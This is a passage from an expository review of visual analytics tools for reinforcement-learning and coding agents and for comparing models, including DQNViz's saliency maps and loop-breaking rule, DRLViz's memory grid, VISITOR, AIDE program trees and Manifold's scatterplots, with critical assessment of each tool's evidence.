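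By epoch 120, the agent was digging tunnels, and bouncing followed as soon as the ball got through. The paddle was usually at the left edge during bouncing. The network's estimate of future reward rose during the digging and began to fall when the bouncing started. This makes sense because each brick the ball destroys leaves fewer points to earn. Zahavy and colleagues had also found that estimates rose as the tunnel got deeper, using a different display and agent, so the evidence for this rise doesn't come from DQNViz alone.

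The most useful observation was about random moves, which make up 5% of an agent's moves in testing. Some ended a long stretch of hesitating, while others interrupted the paddle on its way to the ball and made the agent lose a life. Wang and colleagues wondered whether the agent could have the helpful random moves without the harmful ones, which led to the experiment described below.

### How guided backpropagation works

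DQNViz makes its saliency maps with guided backpropagation, a method from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). Like ordinary backpropagation, it works backwards through the layers and calculates a gradient at each neuron. The gradient estimates how much the chosen filter's activation would change if that neuron's output rose slightly.

Guided backpropagation differs from the ordinary kind only at the ReLUs, the functions that turn negative sums into zero. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) sets out the rules side by side. The ordinary method passes a gradient back only if the sum that entered the ReLU was positive, since otherwise a small change to the sum would have no effect. An older method called deconvnet ignores the sum and passes back only positive gradients. Guided backpropagation applies both conditions. For four neurons, this could give:

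| Sum entering the ReLU | Gradient from the layer above | Ordinary | Deconvnet | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third neuron is active but lowers the activation that the user wants to explain. Guided backpropagation drops it and any other neuron that lowers that activation, so the image contains only what raises the activation.

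However, guided backpropagation no longer computes a true gradient, as *Striving for Simplicity* acknowledges. Suppose a bright pixel feeds two neurons equally, and a filter in the next layer subtracts the second neuron's output from the first's. The two effects cancel, so the pixel doesn't affect the filter and the ordinary gradient is zero. But guided backpropagation blocks the negative path and keeps the positive one, so it marks the pixel as important.

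### The images at epochs 0, 10 and 120

To see how the network changed, Wang and colleagues took one segment from epoch 120 and made images of it with the weights from epochs 0, 10 and 120. (The patent gives the first as epoch 1.) In this segment, the agent fires the ball, which bounces off the edges of the screen, and the paddle moves left and then right to catch it. For each set of weights, they combined the images from all 160 filters.

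The marked pixels traced the ball's whole path with the weights from epoch 120, but missed parts of it with earlier weights. The patent gives this as a possible reason the agent missed the ball early in training, and calls the agent "partially blind". The number of marked pixels also fell over training, especially in the third layer. The strip at the top edge of the playing area, which has no bearing on the right move, gradually lost its marks.

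Filters didn't always keep the same role from one segment to another. Filter 16 in the third layer marked the ball both here and in a segment where the agent dug a tunnel, but filter 23 in the second layer marked the ball here and the top-left tunnel in the other segment. So a label such as "ball filter" can be wrong if it is based on a single segment.

The combined image is doubtful evidence of blindness, because it merges the moments when different filters peak, and the program picks those moments again for each set of weights. If most filters in an untrained network peak at the same few moments, the combined image will show the ball in only a few places. If the trained filters peak at many different moments, their images will trace the ball's whole path, even if no filter has become better at detecting it. Showing all three networks the same states would distinguish a difference in detection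 from a difference in when the filters peak.

### Do such images depend on what the network learned?

The best-known objection to guided backpropagation, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, came out in 2018, the same year as DQNViz. In it, Adebayo and colleagues argued that an image meant to explain a network should change when the network's weights do. Their test replaces the trained weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the last layer to the first, and compares the images before and after. For a simple formula such as $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient passes the test because it is just the two weights.

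Guided backpropagation does badly on this test. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that its images stay similar even after every layer has random weights, while those from the ordinary gradient change a lot. It concludes that guided backpropagation is essentially an edge detector. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, among the methods it tested, all those that leave the gradients unmodified did respond to randomised weights, so the problem comes from modifying the gradients and not from saliency maps in general.

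This is a serious problem for DQNViz because the ball, the paddle and the bricks are nearly the only things in Breakout with edges. A method that marked edges and ignored the network's weights would still produce convincing images of a network responding to the ball.

In DQNViz's favour, its images changed during training, whereas a pure edge detector would have kept marking the top of the playing area. The published tests also started from the output of an image classifier, while DQNViz starts from single filters, some in the first layer. Randomising the layers above a filter can't change its image, so a fair test would have to randomise the filter's own layer and those below it. Neither the patent nor the slides reports such a test.

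In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) raised a broader objection that applies even to methods that pass the test. They reviewed how researchers used saliency maps of game-playing agents and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to refute. They proposed turning each explanation into a prediction about what would happen if the game were different, and applied this to three kinds of saliency map on Atari games. They concluded that the maps are better for exploring than for explaining. For DQNViz, researchers could erase or move the ball in the recorded screens and check whether filter 16 responds differently.

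Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, replied that a prediction may have failed because the person misread the map, even if the map was fine. They preferred tests that a computer can run without anyone interpreting the maps. They used DQN agents for four games, including Breakout, to examine methods that hide or blur part of the screen and measure how much the network's output changes.

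One popular method, which blurs small circles of the screen, produced a map that barely changed when the researchers randomised the network's last layer. The method added up the changes in the estimates for all the actions, and measuring only the chosen action largely fixed the problem. In a second test, the researchers fully obscured the screen and then restored its pixels, starting with those the map marked as most important. If the map is right, the network's estimate should rise quickly.

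The results depended heavily on how they obscured the screen. For the Pac-Man agent, maps made by covering patches in black scored 3.08 when the test also used black, but 0.54 when it used random noise. Maps made with grey patches scored 0.32 in the black test and 2.98 in the noise test. Random maps scored 0.53 and 0.85, so both the black-patch and grey-patch maps were much better than chance in one test and worse than chance in the other.

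Wells and Bednarz (2021), in *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning*, describe a study in which saliency maps made by blurring the screen helped non-experts identify agents that had learned to rely on irrelevant details. But Huber and colleagues warn that user studies alone may measure how convincing a map looks.

Researchers still use both the maps and the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses the randomisation test to check the maps from a new image classifier, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists DQNViz among the visual toolkits for understanding agents. Some newer work goes further and changes the network to see whether a picture was right. Patel and colleagues (2026), for example, suppressed the groups in their graphs of language models and measured the effect on the answer. The filter images in DQNViz haven't been tested this way, so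 they remain suggestions.

### Playing without random moves

The work on random moves is much better supported. It began with a guess that a well-trained agent doesn't need them, since its own choice should usually be better. Wang and colleagues took the agent after 200 epochs, set the random rate to zero and let it play for 25,000 steps.

The agent played well for about 1,080 steps and then lost a life. After that it did nothing for roughly 15,000 steps, with a score of 374 and no ball on the screen, because it never fired a new one. The game eventually crashed.

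The agent couldn't get out of this by itself. With no ball in play and the paddle at rest, every screen was the same, so the network kept producing the same estimates and the agent kept choosing the same action. It may never have needed to learn to fire reliably, because 10% of its moves in training were random and some of those would have fired the ball.

### A rule for getting out of loops

Wang and colleagues then wrote a rule that makes a random move only when the agent seems to be stuck. The first version checked the last 20 steps and did nothing if the agent had earned any reward in that time. Otherwise, it made a random move if the agent had repeated a single action throughout, or a sequence of two to seven actions at least three times. For example, the next move would be random if the agent had just repeated "right, left, nothing" six times without earning a reward.

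The rule ended short loops, though sometimes only after several attempts. When the agent had done nothing for 20 steps, the first random move was also "do nothing". The rule triggered again at once, and a move to the left ended the loop. But later the agent got into a loop of about 50 steps, in which the paddle moved back and forth between the middle of the screen and the left edge while the ball retraced the same path. The rule couldn't detect a sequence that long, and the game crashed again.

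The long loop started with about ten moves to the left, so they next shortened the record to ten steps to make the rule react to those moves. The rule did react, but the agent returned to the loop after each random move until the game crashed.

The final version keeps a record of 100 steps, looks for sequences of up to 50 actions and makes a random move if a sequence repeats twice without a reward. The limit is 50 because, according to the patent, the ball takes at most about 50 steps to travel from the paddle to the bricks and back. In 25,000 steps, the agent now played 12 games, scored 5,223 points and made 501 random moves, without getting stuck for long.

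The trajectory view and videos in DQNViz showed that the agent was stuck in a 50-step loop, so Wang and colleagues knew what to change. A chart of average rewards might have shown that the first two versions failed, but it could not have shown the loop.

### The results over 25,000 steps

Wang and colleagues compared the final rule with random rates of 5%, the usual setting for tests, and 2%, which gives about as many random moves as the rule does. They report averages over 10 runs of 25,000 steps. The last three rows here come from dividing those averages.

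| | 5% random | Loop rule | 2% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 4,198.6 | 4,899.2 | 3,780.8 |
| Random moves | 1,269.4 | 503 | 492.1 |
| Games | 16.6 | 11.4 | 9.9 |
| Reward per game | 253 | 430 | 382 |
| Steps per game | 1,506 | 2,193 | 2,525 |
| Reward per 1,000 steps | 168 | 196 | 151 |

The rule earned about 700 points (17%) more than the 5% rate and about 1,100 points (30%) more than the 2% rate. The patent's text gives the first difference as about 800, which doesn't match its own table.

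The agent scored 51% more per game with 2% random moves than with 5%, but its total reward was lower. With fewer random moves to spoil its catches, it kept each ball in play longer, which raised its score per game but also made its games 68% longer. Since every run had the same number of steps, it finished far fewer games, and its reward per step fell by 10%.

Some of the extra time was probably spent in loops. If the agent has stopped firing the ball and random moves are spread evenly over the four actions, a random move will fire it after about 80 steps on average at the 5% rate and about 200 at the 2% rate. Scoring would also slow down in long games, because fewer bricks are left to hit. The published figures don't include the number of steps spent in loops, so it's hard to tell how much each effect matters.

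Whether the 2% rate is worse than the 5% rate therefore depends on the measure. The 2% rate is better for the score in a single game, which is what most players care about. The rule beats both rates on either measure. Its comparison with the 2% rate is especially informative, because the two had almost the same number of random moves and differed mainly in when those moves happened. The rule's games were 13% shorter, yet their scores were 13% higher.

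The rule's lead over the 5% rate could well be real, since an average of ten runs is steadier than a single run, but readers can't check because neither the patent nor the slides report how much the runs varied. The single run described above scored 5,223, which is 324 points above the rule's average, a gap nearly half the size of that lead.

The test also somewhat favored the rule. Wang and colleagues designed the rule after watching this agent fail at this game and changed it twice after further failures, then measured it on the same game, apparently with the same agent. They tried only two fixed rates, and a rate of 3% or 4% might have done better than either. A much simpler rule, such as firing the ball whenever none is in play, might have produced part of the gain. They also don't measure how long it takes to check for patterns.

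### Testing the rule is not the same as training with it

Wang and colleagues tested the rule on an agent that had already finished training, during test steps in which its weights didn't change. The results show that the rule makes a trained agent play better, but not that it helps an agent learn, although their slides present it as a way to improve training.

The patent describes using the rule in training, starting with no random moves and adding them when the program detects a loop, but it gives no results. This could easily harm training. An agent that hit a low-value brick every 50 steps would never trigger the rule, and without random moves it might never learn that digging a tunnel scores more points.

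A second proposal in the patent changes which stored steps the agent learns from. The program would group segments as described above and draw more steps from the groups with the highest average reward, rather than sampling the replay memory with equal probability. Three groups might supply 60%, 30% and 10% of the steps, for example. Another version favours the groups in which the network's estimates were furthest from their targets. This version seems more promising because it concentrates on what the network still gets wrong, whereas favouring high rewards would show the agent fewer of its own mistakes. The patent reports no test of either version.

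### What the experts' case studies can support

Wang and colleagues evaluated DQNViz through case studies with deep learning experts. The experts used the statistics to choose epochs, looked for patterns in the games and watched the videos to work out what had caused hesitation or repetition. Wells and Bednarz point out that all the experts had been involved in building the system, so its usefulness to anyone else was still unknown.

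The study didn't include a comparison group of experts who had only the usual training charts, so we can't say how much faster DQNViz made the experts' work, or whether they would have found the loops by watching a few games. Still, one of their observations led to a rule with measurable results, which many case studies of such tools lack.

Wells and Bednarz found the same shortage of user studies across the 25 papers they reviewed, along with a heavy reliance on toy examples. They also describe a larger study, in which 120 people watched an agent play the strategy game *StarCraft II* and then tried to predict its next action. Those who received explanations from the agent understood it better than those who didn't, but didn't trust it significantly more. A similar test for DQNViz could ask people to predict when an agent was about to get stuck.

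Wang and colleagues call DQNViz an initial attempt and say it focuses on Atari games with simple action spaces, mainly Breakout. The patent shows that hesitating also occurs in Pong and suggests using the rule there, but gives no scores. Even for a similar game, someone would have to write new reward patterns and choose a new maximum loop length, since the 50-step limit comes from the time a ball takes to cross the screen in Breakout.

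## DRLViz and later tools for agents with memory and harder tasks

DQNViz suits an agent that sees the whole game and moves along a single line. Its network receives the last four screens and keeps nothing else from one step to the next. A robot searching a building for someone's keys sees only what is in front of it, can walk and turn, and has to remember the rooms it has left. *DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) presents a visual analytics tool that displays what such an agent holds in memory.

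### A memory made of 128 numbers

A recurrent neural network keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and updates it at every step. Jaunet and colleagues trained such a network to play in ViZDoom, a research version of the 1990s shooting game Doom. At each step the agent receives a colour image of the 90 degrees in front of it. Convolutional layers reduce the image to a list of features, and a recurrent layer combines these with the previous hidden state to produce a new hidden state. The last layer turns this into a probability for each of five actions, such as "forward" or "forward and right". The hidden state is the agent's only memory of earlier steps, and in the main study it had 128 numbers between −1 and 1.

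The recurrent layer is a gated recurrent unit. For each number in the hidden state it calculates a proposed new value $\tilde{h}_t$ and a gate $z_t$, between 0 and 1, that sets how much of the proposal to accept:

$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\,h_{t-1} + z_t\,\tilde{h}_t$$

If the current value is −0.8 and the proposed value is 0.6, a gate of 0.01 gives a new value of −0.786, and a gate of 0.9 gives 0.46. A nearly closed gate therefore lets the network keep a value for many steps.

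The agent needed memory for its task, which was to collect a green armour, a red armour, a health pack and a blue "soul-sphere", in that order, within 525 steps. Taking an item out of order killed the agent immediately. The walls and items were in new places in every game, so an agent that passed the soul-sphere early could save time later by remembering where it was.

### Sorting and filtering the grid

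DRLViz draws the hidden state as a grid with a row for each number (which Jaunet and colleagues call a memory element) and a column for each step. Negative values are blue, positive values are orange and values near zero are grey. The grid for a full game with 128 elements has 67,200 cells. The rows start in an arbitrary order because training doesn't place related elements next to each other, so the user sorts them based on the whole game or a selected part of it.

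| Order | Rows at the top |
|---|---|
| Activation | Largest values, ignoring sign |
| Change | Most change from step to step |
| Stable | Least change from step to step |
| Similar | Average in the selected stretch differs most from the average over the game |

The last name is confusing, since the order finds rows that behave differently during the stretch. Jaunet and colleagues describe the rows with the highest activation as those most involved in decisions, and argue that modern training methods make it very unlikely that an unused element will have a large value. This assumption has the same weakness as the sizes of Tzeng and Ma's hidden nodes, since an element can have a large value without affecting the decision.

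Other views help the user choose a stretch. They show the agent's path from above, a t-SNE map of the hidden states, the action probabilities, and a video with saliency maps. Line charts show simulator data, such as whether a health pack is in view, and the user can drag one of these lines over the grid to look for rows that follow it.

One of the charts measures how undecided the agent is, as 1 minus the variance of the action probabilities. Jaunet and colleagues give its range as 0 to 1. But with five actions, the variance is only 0.16 when the agent is completely certain, so the measure runs from 0.84 to 1 unless the program rescales it.

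### Why the agent took the poison

Jaunet and colleagues show how a user can trace an error by an agent with 512 memory elements that had to gather health packs and avoid vials of poison. The agent died from poison in two of 20 recorded games. The user selected the stretch in which it picked up the three vials that killed it and sorted the rows by "similar". The top row was light orange for most of the game, turned blue when the agent took poison, and then gradually changed back. The user interpreted this row as a record of the agent's health, which the network never received as an input.

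At the second-to-last vial, the row didn't turn blue, although the saliency map marked the vial. In the video, the agent tried to dodge, the vial left its field of view, and the agent hit it anyway. The user thought the agent had registered a successful dodge. About 20 steps later, the agent picked up another vial together with a health pack, perhaps because its memory still indicated that it had enough health, and died.

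This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one row out of 512, chosen because it stood out in that stretch, and some row would stand out in any stretch. A direct test would set that row's element to its "poisoned" value after the missed vial and check whether the agent avoided the next one. Jaunet and colleagues present findings like this as hypotheses.

### Three experts and their flags

Three researchers who build such agents tried DRLViz on the four-item task. After a ten-minute demonstration, each used it for 35 minutes. The first had built the agent and the task, and was the main collaborator in designing the tool.

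All three experts looked for "flags", elements that seem to store a yes or a no. The first expert found two elements that were blue while the agent searched for the soul-sphere and grey for nearly all the rest of the game, and he read them as "health pack collected". But they had turned blue four steps before the agent collected the pack, so they might mark that it was within reach. He also noticed a run of almost 15 right turns in the action chart. The video showed the agent turning around in a dead end, and later in the game it made a similar run of turns in the same dead end. He concluded that the agent's memory didn't include the dead end, but the memory may have included it without the agent using the information.

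The second expert found an element that seemed to record that the agent had seen the health pack. He also saw the agent pass the soul-sphere too early in one game, when the saliency map didn't highlight it and the memory didn't visibly change. When the agent came across the soul-sphere again after collecting the other three items, the map highlighted it and the memory changed.

The third expert's element is the most instructive because he checked it in other games. In the first game, it was blue until the green armour came into view and orange afterwards, so he read it as "green armour seen". He then found a game in which it started out grey. That game began with no armour in view, whereas the first had begun with the red armour in view, so he changed the label to "an armour seen". He later added "green armour collected", because the element stayed orange after the agent collected the green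 armour, even with the red armour in view. The label based on the first game alone was wrong, and the final one is complicated enough that a few more games might have changed it again.

The experts concluded that the agent works on one item at a time and stores which items it has collected, but not where it has seen the others. The second expert's flag doesn't fit this conclusion well, because it held information about an item the agent hadn't collected yet.

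The people who tested DRLViz called it interesting and easy to use, but none found the zoom intuitive, and they kept losing sight of the rows they wanted to follow. Two had trouble understanding the sorting orders, especially one based on t-SNE. One felt "overwhelmed at first". They rated the t-SNE map of hidden states as the most useful view, ahead of the new grid. Zahavy and colleagues had already used this kind of map for agents without memory.

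### Switching memory off, or changing what the agent sees

Jaunet and colleagues ran one experiment on the health-pack agent's memory. They set chosen elements to zero before each decision and averaged the results over 100 games.

| Elements kept | Steps survived | Health packs | Poison vials | Average health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 504.0 | 37.6 | 4.3 | 81.5 |
| The 256 most active | 493.9 | 37.9 | 4.7 | 81.6 |
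| 12 picked out with DRLViz | 462.3 | 34.4 | 4.9 | 78.0 |

Keeping 12 of the 512 memory elements preserved 92% of the survival time. This would be stronger evidence for the choice of elements if the table also had rows for 12 elements chosen at random and for no memory at all. Health packs lie all over the map, and an agent that walks towards any pack in view may do nearly as well. With 12 elements, the agent was also constantly undecided, ran in circles and bumped into walls, which the averages do not fully reflect.

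DRLIVE is a later system for recurrent agents in Atari games, presented by Wang, Zhang and colleagues in *Visual Analytics for RNN-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Wang, who led the project, was also the first author of DQNViz. DRLIVE ranks the agent's memory cells by several measures and lets the user alter the inputs to see what a cell has captured. For example, a user who suspects that a cell tracks the ball could erase the ball from the screen and check whether the cell's value changes.

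This is better evidence than watching a cell and a ball change together, because both might follow something else, such as the time since the last bounce. It shows what the cell responds to, but not whether the agent uses it. Testing that requires changing the cell while leaving the screen alone, as the zeroing experiment did. A convincing case that a cell is a "flag" would need both kinds of evidence.

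### Comparing reward designs

Designers usually train an agent several times, with different settings and rewards. A higher total reward doesn't show which reward design is better, because each design counts different things. ReLVis, by Saldanha and colleagues, addresses this by recording the state, action and reward at every step of many training runs. It covers tasks whose actions are continuous quantities, such as the force of a motor, which DQNViz's coloured circles can't represent.

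Each game appears as a "squiggle", a thumbnail of the path its states trace when principal component analysis projects them onto a plane. Games with similar behaviour have similar squiggles. The user can arrange the squiggles by reward and time, or group them by similarity, and click one to watch the game's video.

In one task, an agent has to drive a car up a steep hill. One reward design rewarded the agent only for reaching the top, and another rewarded height at every moment. With the first, the agent learned to back up the neighbouring hill to gain momentum. With the second, it mostly pushed forward, which brings some reward immediately, but it took longer to reach the top. Total reward wouldn't have shown this difference. However, the comparison used one run of each design, out of 141 recorded for this task, and another pair might have looked different.

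In a harder task, a two-legged robot learned to walk and later lost the ability. Saldanha and colleagues noticed that its behaviour changed quickly during training and suggested smaller training steps, but don't report trying them. They were also the only users in the evaluation.

### Comparing agents on one map

*VISITOR*, by Metz, Bykovets and colleagues (2023), puts the games of several agents, or of one agent at several stages of training, on the same map. It projects all the states together with UMAP, so a given place on the map means the same thing for every agent. To show where agents' paths diverge, the program merges nearly identical states, bundles the paths between them, and highlights the states where a bundle splits. A second map shows the network's activations for the same states. If two states are far apart on the first map but close together on the second, the agent may not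 be able to distinguish them.

Before building their tool, Metz and colleagues interviewed experts, who expected little from looking at the individual hidden-state values that DRLViz displays. None of the experts regularly used saliency maps or similar methods. They mostly relied on reward charts and videos.

Eight experts tested VISITOR. Six took part in the first round, and two of them returned with two new experts to test the redesigned version. Metz and colleagues counted how many experts found specific things, which is unusual in this field.

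| Game | What the experts had to notice | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | The ball breaking through the wall, and other key events | 8 of 8 |
| Breakout | Narrow misses by the paddle | 6 of 8 |
| Seaquest | The agent learning to surface for oxygen | 4 of 5 |
| Seaquest | The need to collect divers before surfacing | 2 of 5 |

These counts are limited evidence of how useful the maps were. The experts navigated mainly with the reward chart, the game screens and a time slider. Many of them had trouble interpreting the map, and the researchers had to encourage them to use it. The clearest evidence for the map comes from Seaquest, where two experts first recognised the surfacing behaviour from a pattern on it. The study also had no comparison group that used only a reward chart and videos.

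The first-round experts rated VISITOR's suitability for comparing agents at 4.4 out of 7. After the redesign the rating was 6.0, but it came from two people who had not seen the first version.

Six of the eight also suggested a fix for the Breakout agent's narrow misses. The agent chose its moves at random according to their probabilities, and they proposed that it always take the most probable one. Metz and colleagues count this suggestion as correct but give no scores for it. The change may well help, but the Breakout agent in DQNViz got stuck when the tool's developers removed its random moves.

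*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) takes up another idea from DQNViz, searching for patterns of play. Users of its system, ASQ-IT, build a description of the behaviour they want, and the program converts it into a logical formula about the order of events and shows matching clips. People without expert knowledge could use it, and in user studies it worked better for debugging than a fixed summary of the agent's behaviour. DRLViz, ReLVis and VISITOR all lack such a comparison with an alternative.

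### A tree of 30 programs

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* found only ten works that use visual analysis to explain an agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), fewer than in any of its other categories of policy explanation. Much of the newer work concerns agents built on language models. Their records are readable text and code, but there is far too much for a person to read.

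The best-documented example is again from DQNViz's first author, Wang. In *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied AIDE, an agent that writes machine-learning programs in Python. AIDE writes five drafts, then repeatedly picks an earlier program to debug or improve, and stops after 30 programs. They ran AIDE on a house-price prediction task 20 times with each of five language models, producing 3,000 programs. They recorded each program's plan, code, output, running time and prediction error.

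A run appears as a tree in which each program branches off from the one it was meant to fix or improve. Working programs are green and broken ones red, and a thicker line means more of the code changed. Clicking on two programs shows the lines of code that differ. Since many edits only rename a variable or reword a message, the system also compares programs with such differences removed. A heatmap of these comparisons marks pairs of programs that do exactly the same thing. Other views project all 3,000 programs onto a plane and count the software packages each model used.

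In one run of 30 programs, the programs within each of three groups (16–19, 20–21 and 23–29) were functionally identical, so ten programs only repeated an earlier one. These repeats waste little time on house prices, but a common benchmark for such agents allows each program nine hours.

The trees also showed the agent repeating the same mistake. It tried a package that wasn't installed, replaced it, and tried it again a few programs later, because the prompt for a new program left out most of the earlier failures. AIDE's memory is the text that goes into the next prompt, so people can read it directly instead of inferring it from coloured cells. Two of the experts in the study asked for a view of the prompts.

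The third discovery concerned the rule for choosing which program to improve. AIDE always took the best one so far, and programs 23–29 were all failed attempts to improve number 22. The rule was no secret, but the experts had overlooked it until they saw the wide, fruitless branches. They replaced it with a random choice that favours programs with lower error:

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(-e_i/T)}{\sum_k \exp(-e_k/T)}$$

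Here $e_i$ is a program's error, and the temperature T sets how strongly the rule favors programs with lower error. The errors in that part of the tree ran from 0.121 to 0.124. With T = 1, the best of these programs would be only 0.3% more likely to be picked than the worst, so the choice would be almost random. With T = 0.001, it would be 20 times as likely. Wang and colleagues report better solutions "in certain applications", especially when the temperature is carefully tuned, but give no figures. To address the repeated mistakes and duplicate programs, the experts proposed a list of known bugs and an instruction to differ from earlier attempts. Tests of the bug list and the new selection rule were still under way.

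One language model looked much worse than the others because most of its programs were broken. The package counts showed that they broke because the model kept choosing LightGBM, which wasn't installed. One expert pointed out that the model may be no worse than the rest, only less flexible. Installing LightGBM and running the model again would settle that.

Five experts took part, two of whom had helped decide what the system should do, and none used a rival tool for comparison. One pointed out that AIDE's programs calculate their own scores, and that in another task some used the training data or got the calculation wrong. The tree then shows an unreliable score beside a green circle, and the agent may try to improve the wrong program.

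### Tools from 2026

A language-model agent can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time, and several tools from 2026 help developers compare its runs. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lines up repeated runs by what the agents had found out, for example "extracted the database schema", regardless of how they got there. A developer can then look for the first milestone that the failed runs missed. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) turns the logs of software agents into graphs for the same kind of comparison, and *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) does so for agents that call external tools.

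*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for researchers who leave an agent to work for hours or days and come back to many papers, experiments and reports. The tool draws the run as a tree of the directions the agent pursued, put off or ruled out, with its reasons, and links each result to the decision behind it. Fourteen researchers each reviewed one long run with Atlas and another with a baseline, an ordinary chat window and list of files. Both versions included the full transcript. Participants reported a clearer view of the agent's decisions and a much lower workload with Atlas.

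Those are participants' reports of how the work felt, and participants could easily tell which version was new. A tidy tree can also make people feel they understand a run when they have missed the decision that spoiled it. A stricter test would plant a bad decision in each run, such as a scoring rule that discards half the correct answers, and count how many people find it.

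## How Manifold compares models by their inputs and outputs alone

Each of the tools for agents depends on how one kind of agent works, and CNNVis draws only convolutional networks. A company that runs many kinds of model, as the ride-hailing company Uber did, would need a separate tool for each. *From Predictive to Generative* (Wang, Wang and Chen, 2024), a history of Uber's machine learning platform, reports that most of the company's models before 2019 were built from decision trees, but some teams used neural networks. *Manifold* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) presents a visual analytics system that visualization researchers designed at Uber with machine learning researchers and engineers.

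Manifold is model-agnostic, meaning it uses only a model's inputs and outputs. For each case it needs the input features, every model's prediction and the right answer. The branches of a decision tree and the weights of a network have little in common to compare in a diagram, but a user can compare the two models' answers for the same case. Zhang and colleagues add that lessons from the inside of one model, such as how to adjust its training, often don't carry over to a model that works differently.

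The Manifold paper also suggests that a familiar model can help a user understand an unfamiliar one, because models with similar results usually share some logic. This inference is weak, because two models that are both right on nearly every case will agree on nearly every case even if their logic differs.

### Inspection, explanation and refinement

Zhang and colleagues divide the work into three phases, which overlap in practice. In the inspection phase, the user compares the models' overall scores and then picks a group of cases to study. These might be cases the user already knows well or cases that share a feature. The most useful group for finding faults is what Zhang and colleagues call a symptom set, which contains cases selected because a model's results on them are wrong or suspicious. One example is all the cases that a new model gets wrong and the older models get right.

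In the explanation phase, the user looks for features that distinguish the symptom set. If a model labels some class A cases as B, the user can check which of their features resemble those of the real Bs more than those of the other As. Zhang and colleagues warn that such a feature may not be causing the errors, so they include a refinement phase. The user changes the model or its features based on the explanation, retrains the model and measures the result.

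Manifold helps least in the third phase, refinement, which is also the most laborious. Zhang and colleagues say that the user needs a comprehensive understanding of the model's internal mechanism to find a sensible change. The first two phases don't require this knowledge.

### Four predictions on one plot

Manifold's main display is a table of small scatterplots, with a row for each pair of models and a column for each class. In Zhang and colleagues' first study, the models predict whether an excerpt of horror writing is by Edgar Allan Poe, H. P. Lovecraft or Mary Shelley. Each point in the Lovecraft column is an excerpt. Its distance from zero on the horizontal axis is model A's score for Lovecraft, between 0 and 1, and its distance on the vertical axis is model B's. If a model predicts another author, the point goes on the negative side of that model's axis. Excerpts that Lovecraft wrote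 are blue, and all others are red.

Here are four invented excerpts, with each model's scores for Poe, Lovecraft and Shelley in that order:

| Excerpt | True author | Model A | Model B | Point in the Lovecraft plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lovecraft | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | (0.8, 0.7), blue |
| 2 | Lovecraft | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | (−0.3, 0.7), blue |
| 3 | Poe | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | (−0.1, −0.1), red |
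| 4 | Poe | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | (0.8, −0.2), red |

Excerpt 1 is in the upper right quadrant, where both models give the label "Lovecraft", and its blue colour means that both are right. A red point there would be an excerpt that both wrongly label "Lovecraft". Excerpt 2 is in the upper left, where only B gives that label, and A has missed a Lovecraft excerpt. Excerpt 4 is in the lower right, where only A gives that label, and A is wrong. A user can select all the red points in the lower right quadrant at once to see the false positives that A produced and B avoided.

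Excerpt 3 is in the lower left, where neither model answers "Lovecraft". Zhang and colleagues label this quadrant as agreement, and count both models as correct on its red points. But A answers "Poe" and B answers "Shelley", so the models disagree and B is wrong. Models can't disagree in this quadrant when there are only two classes, because only one other answer is possible, but with three or more the user has to look at the other columns. In the Poe plot, excerpt 3 is at (0.7, −0.2), in a quadrant for disagreement. The plots are linked, so the user can find it by selecting it in the Lovecraft plot.

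Distances on the negative side are also easy to misread. A point at −0.01 belongs to a model that gives Lovecraft a score of 1%, which indicates high confidence that someone else wrote the excerpt. Zhang and colleagues' statement that points near the origin indicate low confidence therefore holds only on the positive side. Two almost identical cases can also be far apart on the plot. A model that scores Poe at 0.50 and Lovecraft at 0.49 is plotted at −0.49, but if those two scores were swapped, the point would jump to 0.50.

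The number of plots grows quickly as models are added. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so three classes require 198 plots, one for each pair and class. Comparing one chosen model with the other 11 reduces the number to 33. The user can also hide the excerpts that both models correctly place outside the class, which otherwise fill the lower left quadrant. When many points overlap, Manifold can replace them with outlines around the dense clusters.

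### When the answer is a number

Regression models predict a quantity instead of a class. For these, each axis shows one model's residual, the predicted value minus the true one. If people rent 100 bikes in an hour and the models predict 130 and 90, the point is at (30, −10). Both models predict too much in the upper right quadrant and too little in the lower left. Points near the origin are the good predictions, unlike in the classification plot, so users have to learn to read the two plots differently.

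There are no classes to put in the columns, so the user chooses another way to divide the cases. For a food delivery, the user could split the predicted time into preparing the food, transporting it and handing it over. Separate plots would show which stage the models get wrong.

### Comparing two groups of cases

After the user selects a symptom set, a second display compares its features with those of other cases. For text, each row is a word or short phrase and each column is a class. Coloured bars show how often the phrase occurs in the selected cases, and grey bars show how often it occurs in the whole class. The user can sort the rows by any bar, or by the difference between two bars.

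To sum up how much two groups differ, Manifold uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $p_i$ is the share of item $i$ in one group and $q_i$ its share in the other, the divergence is

$$D(P \parallel Q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

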